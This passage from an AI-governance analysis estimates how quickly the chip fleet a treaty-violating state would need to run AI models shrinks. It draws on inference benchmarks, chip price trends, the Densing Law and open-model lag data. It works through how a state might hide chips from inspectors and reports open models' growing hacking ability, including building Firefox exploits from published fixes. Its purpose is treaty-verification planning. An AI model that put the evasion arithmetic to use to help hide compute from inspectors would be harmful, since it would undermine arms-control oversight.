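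Developers outside DeepSeek soon had serving software of similar quality. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) describes a test of SGLang, a free serving program, on 96 H100s. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, each eight-chip server handled 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second. A controlled test is easier than live traffic, so this does not prove that SGLang was faster than DeepSeek's system. But a state could have reached throughput of this order without DeepSeek's engineers.

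### One model on successive chips

R1 has become a standard model for comparing chips. MLPerf Inference, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, uses it in two tests. In the offline test, all requests are available at the start, so the system can process them in whatever order is fastest. In the server test, requests arrive at random times and the system must answer within set time limits. The offline test resembles the work of a hidden fleet with a long queue of jobs.

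The table gives R1's throughput per chip. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and the Blackwell Ultra generation arrived in 2025.

| System and date of results | Offline, tokens per second | Server, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, September 2025 | 1,253 | 556 |
| Blackwell Ultra, September 2025 | 5,842 | 2,907 |
| Blackwell Ultra, 288 chips, April 2026 | 8,661 | 5,400 |

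The September figures come from Nvidia, and MLCommons did not verify the Hopper ones. The April row divides the system totals that StorageReview reported by the number of chips. In September, Blackwell Ultra was 4.7 times as fast as Hopper offline and 5.2 times as fast in the server test. By April, better software had made Blackwell Ultra faster. Nvidia advertises a gain of up to 2.7x in the server test over six months, but the 288-chip system gained 1.9x in that test and 1.5x offline. Comparisons between companies are harder because, as The Decoder noted, Nvidia, AMD and Intel submitted different configurations, models and tests.

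SemiAnalysis runs a separate benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), on nearly 1,000 chips that the manufacturers gave it access to. The benchmark reports throughput at several speeds per user. The SemiAnalysis figures below compare the H100 with the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips with fast links between them. Both ran R1 at 8 bits, with inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000.

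| Speed per user, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second per chip | GB300, tokens per second per chip | Gain in throughput | Fall in cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 739 | 8,703 | 12x | 5.9x |
| 71 | 281 | 7,167 | 26x | 13x |
| 97 | 154 | 5,528 | 36x | 18x |

The throughput figures count both input and output tokens, and the model generated only about a ninth of them. At 45 tokens per second per user, an H100 generated about 80 tokens per second, far below the 1,070 from DeepSeek's service. That service ran at half the speed per user, reused more than half its input and had much less input for each token it generated. InferenceX turns off input reuse, so Patel and colleagues describe its results as a minimum.

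Software settings also affect throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports only 74 tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second per user, a tenth of the throughput in the table at nearly the same speed per user. The two tests probably used different settings. A planner should use the higher figure, because a competent operator would look for the better settings.

Much of the newer system's advantage comes from the links between its chips. SemiAnalysis also tested the B300, a server that connects eight Blackwell Ultra chips instead of 72. The 72-chip rack produced 1.9 times as much output per chip as the B300 at 73 tokens per second per user, and 3.7 times as much at 126.

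Memory also affects throughput. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and the two count as equal in H100-equivalents. In results from SemiAnalysis, the H200 produced 1,302 tokens per second at 57 tokens per second per user. At the same speed per user, the H100 should produce between 281 and 739.

A state that can wait for its answers needs less of this new equipment. On another model, GLM-5, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* shows throughput per chip falling from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second as the speed per user rises from 25 to 260 tokens per second. Older chips fall furthest behind newer ones at high speeds, so using them is less of a disadvantage for a fleet that runs slowly. For such a fleet, replacing Hopper chips with Blackwell Ultra probably reduces the number needed by a factor of 5 to 12, the range between the offline MLPerf test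 and the slowest InferenceX comparison.

### Early results for Vera Rubin

Few independent results are available so far for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, reported that early engineering samples running R1 delivered 5.4 times as much throughput per megawatt as the GB200, the first Blackwell rack, and five times as much per dollar. They expect these gaps to widen as the software matures.

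NVIDIA claims a larger gain in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, which compares Vera Rubin with the GB300 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the AgentX coding test. NVIDIA measured the result itself, at 160 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. High speeds favour the newest system, as they did when Patel and colleagues compared the two older systems on R1. They found that the GB300 was up to 100 times as fast as the H100 at 116 tokens per second per user, with the GB300 running a 4-bit model and the H100 an 8-bit one. At 45 tokens per second, with both at 8 bits, the gap was 12x. The 30x figure is therefore a poor guide to how many Vera Rubin chips a fleet would need if it served each user at low speed.

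### Performance per dollar

Over the long run, chips improve more slowly than these comparisons suggest. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives Epoch AI's estimate for leading data-centre chips, based on launch prices plus a share of the server's cost, adjusted for inflation. An earlier Epoch AI study of graphics cards found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a rise of about 33% a year.

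A newer series from Epoch AI divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the total spent on them. By this measure, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. With the 49% rate in place of the 30% estimate, algorithms would explain about 3.1x a year of the fall in cost that Gundlach and colleagues found on science questions, rather than 3.5x.

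Both series use peak arithmetic speed from specification sheets, which can understate the gains for sparse models. By Epoch AI's measure, a GB300 gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. In the R1 test, the GB300 made tokens 5.9 times cheaper even at the lowest speed per user in the table.

The evidence on whether prices reversed this trend in 2026 is thin. Epoch AI's quarterly data end in 2025, so the 49% a year still listed on its trends page in November 2026 can't reflect a later slowdown. SemiAnalysis noted in August that the price of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, kept rising, but its 2026 price lists put an hour on an H200 at $1.22 to $2.05, depending on the type of buyer. That is no higher than the roughly $2 an hour that Erdil and DeepSeek assumed for the older H100 and H800 in 2025. These figures don't suggest a sharp reversal, but a single year's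 price list can't rule out a slower one.

A stall in the price per token would matter less for a covert fleet, because newer chips could still reduce the number of chips it needs. At 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens per second per chip, and SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 1,779. At the prices paid by the largest cloud companies, the H200 costs $1.22 an hour and the B300 costs $2.26, so a million tokens cost $0.34 on the H200 and $0.35 on the B300. A fleet of B300s would still need 45% fewer chips than a fleet of H200s to do the same work.

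### Gains that reach chips already in place

A chip fleet hidden before a treaty began can improve only through better software and new models, unless the state can obtain newer chips. Patel and colleagues tracked R1's throughput over a few months and found that software gains on unchanged chips vary widely.

| Chip | Period | Gain in throughput per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | October 2025 to February 2026 | up to 2x at some speeds |
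| AMD MI355X | December 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2x |
| Nvidia GB200 | a little over a month | 20% at maximum throughput |
| Nvidia H200 | October 2025 to February 2026 | none |

The H200 was the oldest of the four. Patel and colleagues attribute its flat result to software that had worked well from the start and was already close to the chip's theoretical peak on this task. The other chips still had room to improve. The most extreme case they have published since is DeepSeek V4 on AMD chips, which barely worked at first and whose throughput rose more than 100-fold within 26 days of the model's release. Gains like these are mostly one-time corrections, so nobody should project them forward for ten years.

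A new model design can lead to further software tuning, even on old chips. For V4, DeepSeek wrote software that overlaps communication between chips with computation, so the chips spend less time waiting. It ran general inference 1.5 to 1.7 times faster than strong existing software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek has publicly released the Nvidia version.

Some software makes answers faster without reducing the number of chips needed. TileRT, a program that handles only one request at a time, made GLM-5 write 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, three times the best earlier result at the same precision. But it produced about 160 tokens per second per chip, against 240 for a GB300 rack that served 12 users at less than half the speed. A state might want the extra speed for a cyber operation, for instance, but it would need more chips to do the same amount of work.

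Old chips may also get less out of new models over time, because developers design models for the equipment they expect to use. V4-Pro's weights, for example, need more than ten H100s, with 80 GB each, but could fit on three GB300s, with 288 GB each. More memory also helps in large-scale use. SemiAnalysis found that the GB300, which has 50% more memory than the GB200, reached up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput on V4-Pro. A state with only 80 GB chips would miss some of these gains even if it could download every new model.

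Diverting even a small number of new chips would therefore help a cheating state a great deal. At 45 tokens per second per user, about 850 GB300s could match 10,000 H100s at running R1. They would fill twelve racks and, by SemiAnalysis' power figures, draw about 1.8 megawatts, compared with 14 for the H100s. If the state ran R1 slowly enough for the 4.7x gain in MLPerf's offline test to apply, it would need about 2,100 GB300s. Both numbers are well under the 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide in one cluster.

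## What fixed hardware can run as models improve

A state that gets no new chips can still run better models on the ones it has. Several studies measure this without using prices, by fixing the hardware or model size and tracking how ability grows. They are most useful for estimating the minimum number of chips needed to run a model of a given ability, and less useful for fleets running thousands of copies, because a model that fits on a chip may still run slowly there.

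### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how long it takes before the ability of the best models fits on a single consumer graphics card. They used Nvidia's top gaming cards, the RTX 4090, with 24 GB of memory, and its successor, the RTX 5090, with 32 GB, which cost under $2,500. The whole model had to fit in the card's memory with its weights at 4 bits:

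> memory needed = 0.54 bytes × parameters + about 7 GB of key-value cache + about 2 GB of overhead

This allows about 28 billion parameters on the older card and 40 billion on the newer one. Somala and Emberson then fitted a straight line to the record scores of models that fit on a card, and another to the record scores of models of any size. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

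| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of the MMLU exam | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the science questions in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open model from LG, scored 74% in July 2025.

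The study's hardware was not quite fixed, because the limit on model size rose when the RTX 5090 came out. A state with only the older cards would be a little further behind. Among models in the data with fewer than 28 billion parameters, the best score on the science questions was 69%, five percentage points below EXAONE's.

Small models may also owe part of their scores to tuning for the tests, as Somala and Emberson acknowledge. A likely case in their data is Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters. In April 2024 it scored 33% on the science questions, two points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but LM Arena's users rated it 74 points below GPT-4. The first model small enough to run on one graphics card that matched GPT-4's rating there was Google's Gemma 2 27B, a year after that version of GPT-4. So the lag of about a year on LM Arena is probably a better guide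 to practical use than the six or seven months on the other measures.

The GPT-4 example also shows how quickly the minimum number of chips can fall. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. At 4 bits, a model of that size would need twelve H100s, while Gemma 2 27B fits easily on one. Once a model fits on one chip, better models can't reduce the minimum further, and a fleet can shrink only if each chip produces output faster.

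Epoch AI does not seem to have updated the study. Its dated list of work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, runs to late October 2026 and includes no newer version.

### The Densing Law

A steeper trend comes from a team at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers pack into each parameter:

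> capability density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find effective sizes, the team trained six reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, each on several amounts of text. They fitted a curve relating a model's error on the test answers to its size and the amount of its training text. Because models this small mostly guess on the benchmarks, they used larger open models to fit a second curve relating error to score. Working backwards through both curves converts any model's score into an effective size.

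The team measured the density of 29 open base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, using five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. It covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*.

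Doubling every 3.5 months is about 11x a year. At that rate, a state whose chips can hold a 32-billion-parameter model could use the same chips a year later to run the equivalent of a 350-billion-parameter model. Growth of 11x a year is far faster than the 3x a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms.

Several features of the method probably push the figure up. The trend follows only the densest model at each date, and the benchmarks were old and familiar to developers. The reference curve extrapolates from models with less than a billion parameters to models hundreds of times larger. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. They also build small models, and their own MiniCPM is one of their main examples of rising density. Density also leaves out the number of tokens a task takes.

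Even if the law is right, it explains only part of the fall in prices. Tsinghua University says that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 266-fold from the end of 2022 to August 2024. Under the law, density would have risen about 50-fold in those 20 months. The remaining factor of five would have to come from cheaper chips, better serving software and lower profit margins.

### Small models still know less

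The Densing Law seems to hold much better for reasoning than for stored facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on about 1,300 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such answers by reasoning, so it has to store them. Earlier research that Li cites estimated that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter.

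Li compared 100 open models with known release dates. If factual knowledge followed the Densing Law, newer models of a given size would score about 15 points higher each year. The measured gain was less than 2 points a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores depended mainly on size across models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token.

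The minimum size of a hidden fleet also depends on total parameters, so it may hardly fall for abilities that need a lot of detailed knowledge. This fits the results for DeepSeek's distilled models, whose scores were much closer together in mathematics than in science.

A state could get around this problem by giving a small model documents to consult, and Li cites evidence that this works where the model's own recall fails. Missing knowledge would then limit the state only if nobody had written it down or the state couldn't obtain it. Reading documents takes chip time and cache memory, but much less memory than storing a trillion extra parameters.

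### Accuracy per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied models running on computers that people might have in an office. Their metric is the share of questions a model answers successfully, divided by the average power the chip draws. Their test set has about a million questions. Half are real prompts that people sent to ChatGPT, and most of the rest are reasoning problems. A model succeeded on a chat prompt if an AI judge rated its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model.

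The table compares each year's leading local model and machine. The last column is calculated by dividing the share of successes by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and hardware | Questions answered | Accuracy per watt | Implied power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | about 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | about 271 W |
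| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | about 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute 3.1x to better models and 1.7x to better hardware. The 3.1x is the ratio of 71.3% to 23.2%, and the 1.7x matches the fall in power. The models' share therefore measures how many more questions they can answer, not how many fewer chips could do the work the 2023 model could already do. It can grow by at most another 1.4x, from 71.3% to 100%.

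The 3.1x figure is therefore weak support for Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. The hardware also changed, from a card with 24 GB of memory in 2023 to a machine with 128 GB in 2025. GPT-OSS-120B needs about 60 GB for its weights alone at 4 bits per weight, so a state that still had the 2023 card could not have loaded it.

The gain is larger, 18x, when measured by energy per question instead of power, because newer machines also finish sooner. The team attributes 5.9x of this to hardware. The tests ran one question at a time. In a data centre, processing 64 at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy, so these results are a poor guide to a large hidden fleet.

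Desktop computers matter more for a state that avoids data-centre chips. Apple's M4 Max chip reads memory at 546 GB per second. A dense 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 16 GB, so a computer with this chip could write at most about 34 tokens per second for one user. A state could run 10,000 copies of such a model at 20 tokens per second, one on each of 10,000 desktops. DeepSeek's service needed only about 200 data-centre chips to produce the same output from a far larger model. However, an inspector looking for AI chips would not count the desktops.

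Such copies would have more limited abilities. The best single local model succeeded on 88.9% of the chat prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems, and progress since 2023 was markedly slower on the hardest reasoning problems. Choosing the best of more than 20 local models for each question would raise overall success to 88.7%, but the state would have to know in advance which model would answer correctly.

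### How far open models trail closed ones

A state with some data-centre chips can run much larger open-weight models than a gaming card can. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these trail the best closed models by four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number and on which GPT-5 scores 150.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. They recalculated the index many times on resampled scores and counted an open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the samples. This is a lenient test for open models, and the lag rose to six months when the researchers required the open model's own score to be higher. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

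Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag on the Artificial Analysis index. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60.

These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, or nearly eight months instead of four. Part of the difference may arise because some companies host open models badly, which makes the models look worse than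 they are.

### Answering questions and doing long tasks

The lag seems to be longer for agents that work through many steps. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks in 2026. On narrow tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, where an agent has to carry an attack through many stages, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

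| Type of task | Best open model's lag in 2026 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Many public benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Long hacking tasks | 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly, judged from photos | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's comparison is the cleanest because AISI tested the same model on short and long tasks, but it covers only one model in one field. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The gap may be narrowing, since AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models.

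Practical use may also have lagged behind test scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it had matched o1's performance in early 2025. They think two open models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that customers pay for.

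A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

All of these measurements cover open models of any size. The evidence is much weaker for agents that fit on a single card. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference series for software developers, Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months, in late 2027. GLM-5.2 itself trailed the closed models by four to seven months, so the lag would be about two years, twice Epoch AI's upper figure for question answering. Osman calls his forecast conservative. In a transcript from AI Engineer, he also says that running a local model inside a coding agent took at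 least four RTX 3090 cards in mid-2025 and now takes one. This is a practitioner's impression, but a fourfold reduction in about a year is closer to Gundlach and colleagues' 3x than to the Densing Law's 11x.

Memory is one reason to expect agents to reach small hardware later than models that answer single questions. Epoch AI's size limits assume texts of 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, the model's cache grows to about 16 GB, and the limit on an RTX 5090 drops from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. The median input in SemiAnalysis' coding-agent sessions was 88,000 tokens, which at the same rate would take more than 70 GB of cache, over twice the card's memory. A card that can run a model able to answer a science question may therefore not have enough memory for an agent to work on a large program for a day. Newer models with compressed caches need far less memory, so this obstacle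 may not last.

### A year's lag when the frontier moves faster

Being a year behind now means a larger gap in ability than it used to. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the rate increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. A model one year behind the frontier therefore trails by 14 or 15 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

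The larger gap helps a treaty only against a state trying to keep up with the frontier. For a particular ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, the time until it fits on a few chips depends on the lag in months. With faster progress, the models that small hardware can run also improve more each year.

The timing is uncertain for hacking ability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in this ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models lag by six to seven months, they would catch up by about November 2026. A model that runs on a single gaming card would catch up between October 2026 and April 2027 if Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months holds, but not until spring 2028 if Osman's forecast is right. Models may also take longer to match a sudden jump than average lags measured during steady progress suggest.

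Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any ability at the frontier will probably be widely available within a year. That forecast applies if developers keep training larger models and publishing smaller ones. A treaty that stopped both would slow the spread of new abilities, but it could not recall the models people had already downloaded. When it took effect, a state could already have open models four to eight months behind the frontier, and models that run on a single card and are a year or two behind the frontier.

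## How fast the hidden fleet shrinks: estimates and a worked calculation

How long a limit on deployment lasts depends on how many chips a state could hide and how fast the number needed for its work falls.

### How many chips a state could hide

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to keep nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. The project estimates that China could hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of cheating. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the US carries out its side competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any allowance for detection. In the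 scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000, out of roughly 200 million worldwide.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, say about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, inspectors trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1% or 1.5% would be 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, more than the project's median. These figures all come from one team and its collaborators, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

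Chip smuggling into China offers a real-world check. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled in, which would be about a third of the country's total computing power, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. Several hundred thousand chips can evidently be traded illegally, but the smugglers only had to get them past American export controls. A state cheating on a treaty would have to hide running chips from inspectors inside the country for years.

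The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a hidden Chinese project would both stay undetected and advance fast enough to win. One reader of its blog objected that China might run such a project anyway, because a deal that slowed the Americans would be a gain in itself. The estimate is also about winning a race to superintelligence, which makes it less useful for judging a state that only wants to use a model it already has. For that purpose, 500,000 chips is a very large number, equal to a hundred of the 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide. Together the chips would use about as much electricity as 550,000 American homes.

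### From chips to running copies

Erdil's model of inference lets us convert a number of chips into a number of copies. For each AI model, he calculates a good commercial set-up, which specifies how many H100s should share one copy of the weights, how many requests they should handle at once, and how fast each request runs. We count each request in the batch as one copy, since it can work on its own stream of tasks. The last column scales these set-ups to 100,000 chips.

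| Model | H100s per group | Copies per group | Tokens per second per copy | Copies on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 136 | 107 | 1.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 | 725,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | 116 | 457,000 |
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed design) | 100 | 213 | 61 | 213,000 |

The scenario's 500,000 hidden chips could run about 2.3 million copies of DeepSeek-V3, and the median of 1.5 million chips could run nearly 7 million. A thousand chips could run about 4,600.

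These estimates assume short texts, constant work and customers who will pay extra for speed. A hidden fleet with a long queue of jobs could run more copies at a slower speed. DeepSeek's service generated about 1,070 tokens per second per chip at roughly 21 tokens per second for each user, or about 50 copies per chip, compared with fewer than five in Erdil's set-up. At DeepSeek's rate, 100,000 chips would run about 5 million slow copies, which would generate twice as many tokens in total as the 457,000 fast ones.

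A fleet running agents with long histories would support far fewer copies than the table suggests, because the chips must read the cache for the entire text to write each new token. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, needs about 360 kilobytes of cache for each token of text. By Erdil's arithmetic, that comes to 36 gigabytes once a text reaches 100,000 tokens. An H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes per second, so it can write only about 90 tokens per second for all its users combined, however large the batch. DeepSeek-V3's cache is about a sixth of the size, which raises the maximum to around 550 tokens per second, though the extra arithmetic in its attention design often becomes the bottleneck well before that.

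### A job that takes 100,000 chips today

Suppose that some job, done continuously and to a fixed standard, takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that inspectors would catch any hidden fleet larger than 1,000. If the number of chips needed falls by the same factor every year, the time until the job fits is

> years = ln(chips needed today / chips available) / ln(annual reduction factor)

The fleet has to shrink a hundredfold. At 3x a year, that takes ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The table also gives the time until the same job fits on 16 chips, which fill only two ordinary servers, so no inspector could count on finding them.

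| Annual reduction | Where the rate comes from | Years until 1,000 chips suffice | Years until 16 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Low end of the interval for algorithms on science questions | 11.4 | 21.6 |
| 1.7x | Zhu's index of token prices | 8.7 | 16.5 |
| 3x | Algorithms, central estimate | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 5x | Cost per task, science questions | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 6.8x | High end of the interval for algorithms on science questions | 2.4 | 4.6 |
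| 10x | Cost per task, between the science and mathematics estimates | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Zhu's earlier estimate of 2.1x, since corrected, would have given 6.2 years for the first target.

The 3x rate suits this calculation best because a count in H100-equivalents already includes most of the improvement in chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, so a chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two. A rate that also included better hardware would count that improvement twice. The effect of competition on profit margins has to be removed as well. Without these two factors, the yearly fall in cost per task that Gundlach and colleagues measured is about 3x.

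The conversion is imperfect because a thousand H100-equivalents of new chips can do more work than a thousand actual H100s. This doesn't affect a state that hid its chips before the treaty and gets no more.

For a planner, the uncertainty around the 3x estimate matters more than the choice between 3x and 5x. The 90% interval for algorithms on science questions puts the hundredfold point between 2.4 and 11.4 years away. In a ten-year treaty, this limit could fail in the third year or last the full term, and the best available study isn't precise enough to show which.

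The answer also depends on how large the job is compared with the hidden fleet. If a state could hide 500,000 chips, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, it could run five copies of this 100,000-chip job on the day of signing, and the limit would constrain only much larger jobs. A job that takes 10 million chips today would fit on 500,000 in 2.7 years at 3x a year. A job that takes 1,600 chips today would fit on 16 in 4.2 years, the same time the 100,000-chip job needs to fit on 1,000.

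Chips also wear out and become outdated, but not quickly enough to change these results much. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, companies have kept using earlier generations of AI chips to train leading models for about four years. Running a finished model requires less communication between chips than training one, so a hidden fleet should stay useful for longer.

### Testing the calculation

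The formula assumes that the trend stays steady whatever the hidden project does. The next table starts from the 3x rate and changes one assumption at a time, by illustrative amounts.

| Assumption | Years until 1,000 chips suffice | Years until 16 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year throughout | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Real work needs three times the chips that benchmarks suggest | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| The job's tokens grow 1.5x a year | 6.6 | 12.6 |
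| Progress slows by 10% a year | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Progress slows by 20% a year | 8.2 | never |
| Published advances stop after two years, then 1.5x a year | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| No fall in cost per task | never | never |

None of these rows accounts for the chips' memory or arithmetic limits, and the 16-chip column runs into the memory limit. At 4 bits per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 needs 18 H100s just to load, so a state with 16 would have to find a smaller model that could do the job.

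The cache is a harder limit for a large job. Suppose the 100,000 chips were running 457,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each working on a text of 10,000 tokens. At Erdil's figure of about 60 kilobytes per token, the caches alone would take 274 terabytes, the whole memory of about 3,400 H100s, so they could not all fit on 1,000 chips at once. The state could run fewer copies at a time, but each would have to work faster to finish the same job. The highest speed Erdil calculates for this model on H100s is 215 tokens per second, less than double the speed in his table. The hundredfold saving therefore requires smaller caches or shorter answers as well as faster software. DeepSeek's V4 models show that designers can shrink the cache a great deal, at least for very long texts.

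Chip speed also limits how much better serving software can help. In Erdil's set-up, DeepSeek-V3 generates about 530 tokens per second on each H100. At roughly 74 billion operations per token, that uses 2% of the chip's advertised 8-bit speed. He assumes that a chip can sustain at most 70% of the advertised speed, so even perfect serving software could raise throughput only about 35-fold. To reach 100-fold, the state would also need a model that does about a third of the arithmetic per task. This is plausible, since V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and V3 uses 37 billion. But no real service comes close to perfect use of its chips, so in practice smaller models and shorter answers would have to cut the arithmetic per task by much more than a factor of three.

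For 16 chips, the same reasoning gives an absurd result. Even with perfect software, each token would have to require about 177 times less arithmetic than it does in V3, so the model could use only about 200 million parameters per token. Today, models of that size do little better than guessing on standard benchmarks. Shorter answers could provide some of the saving, as when GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on hard mathematics problems with about an eighth of the tokens. Still, the figure of 8.0 years should not be taken at face value for a reduction this large. The smaller reduction, from 1,600 chips to 16, requires only the hundredfold saving.

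**Small fleets.** A fleet that small is also harder to run efficiently. Erdil finds that the efficient group for DeepSeek-V3 is 54 H100s, although nine could hold the weights at 8 bits. For Llama 3 70B, the efficient group falls from 13 chips at 16 bits to four at 4 bits, although one chip could hold the 4-bit weights. He also finds that each new generation of Nvidia chips roughly halves the size of the efficient group. A state with only old chips would not get this benefit.

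A state that wants just a few copies would also have half-empty batches, which raise the cost of each request. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a study of what it costs to run models on rented chips, cites tests on Nvidia's A800 in which the cost fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. It also finds that costs climb steeply when very few requests arrive. If costs fall 3x a year, a 2.6-fold increase would set a hidden project back about 10 months.

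**Longer tasks.** Because the 3x a year already includes changes in answer length on fixed questions, the row for growing tokens applies only to a job that changes. A government might give its agents larger programs to work on, or have them check each result several times, and then

> annual reduction factor = yearly gain on the fixed job / yearly growth in tokens the job requires

With a gain of 3x and growth of 1.5x, the fleet shrinks only 2x a year. But the state chooses this growth and can stop adding checks when it runs short of chips, so longer tasks protect a treaty less than the 6.6 years in the table suggest.

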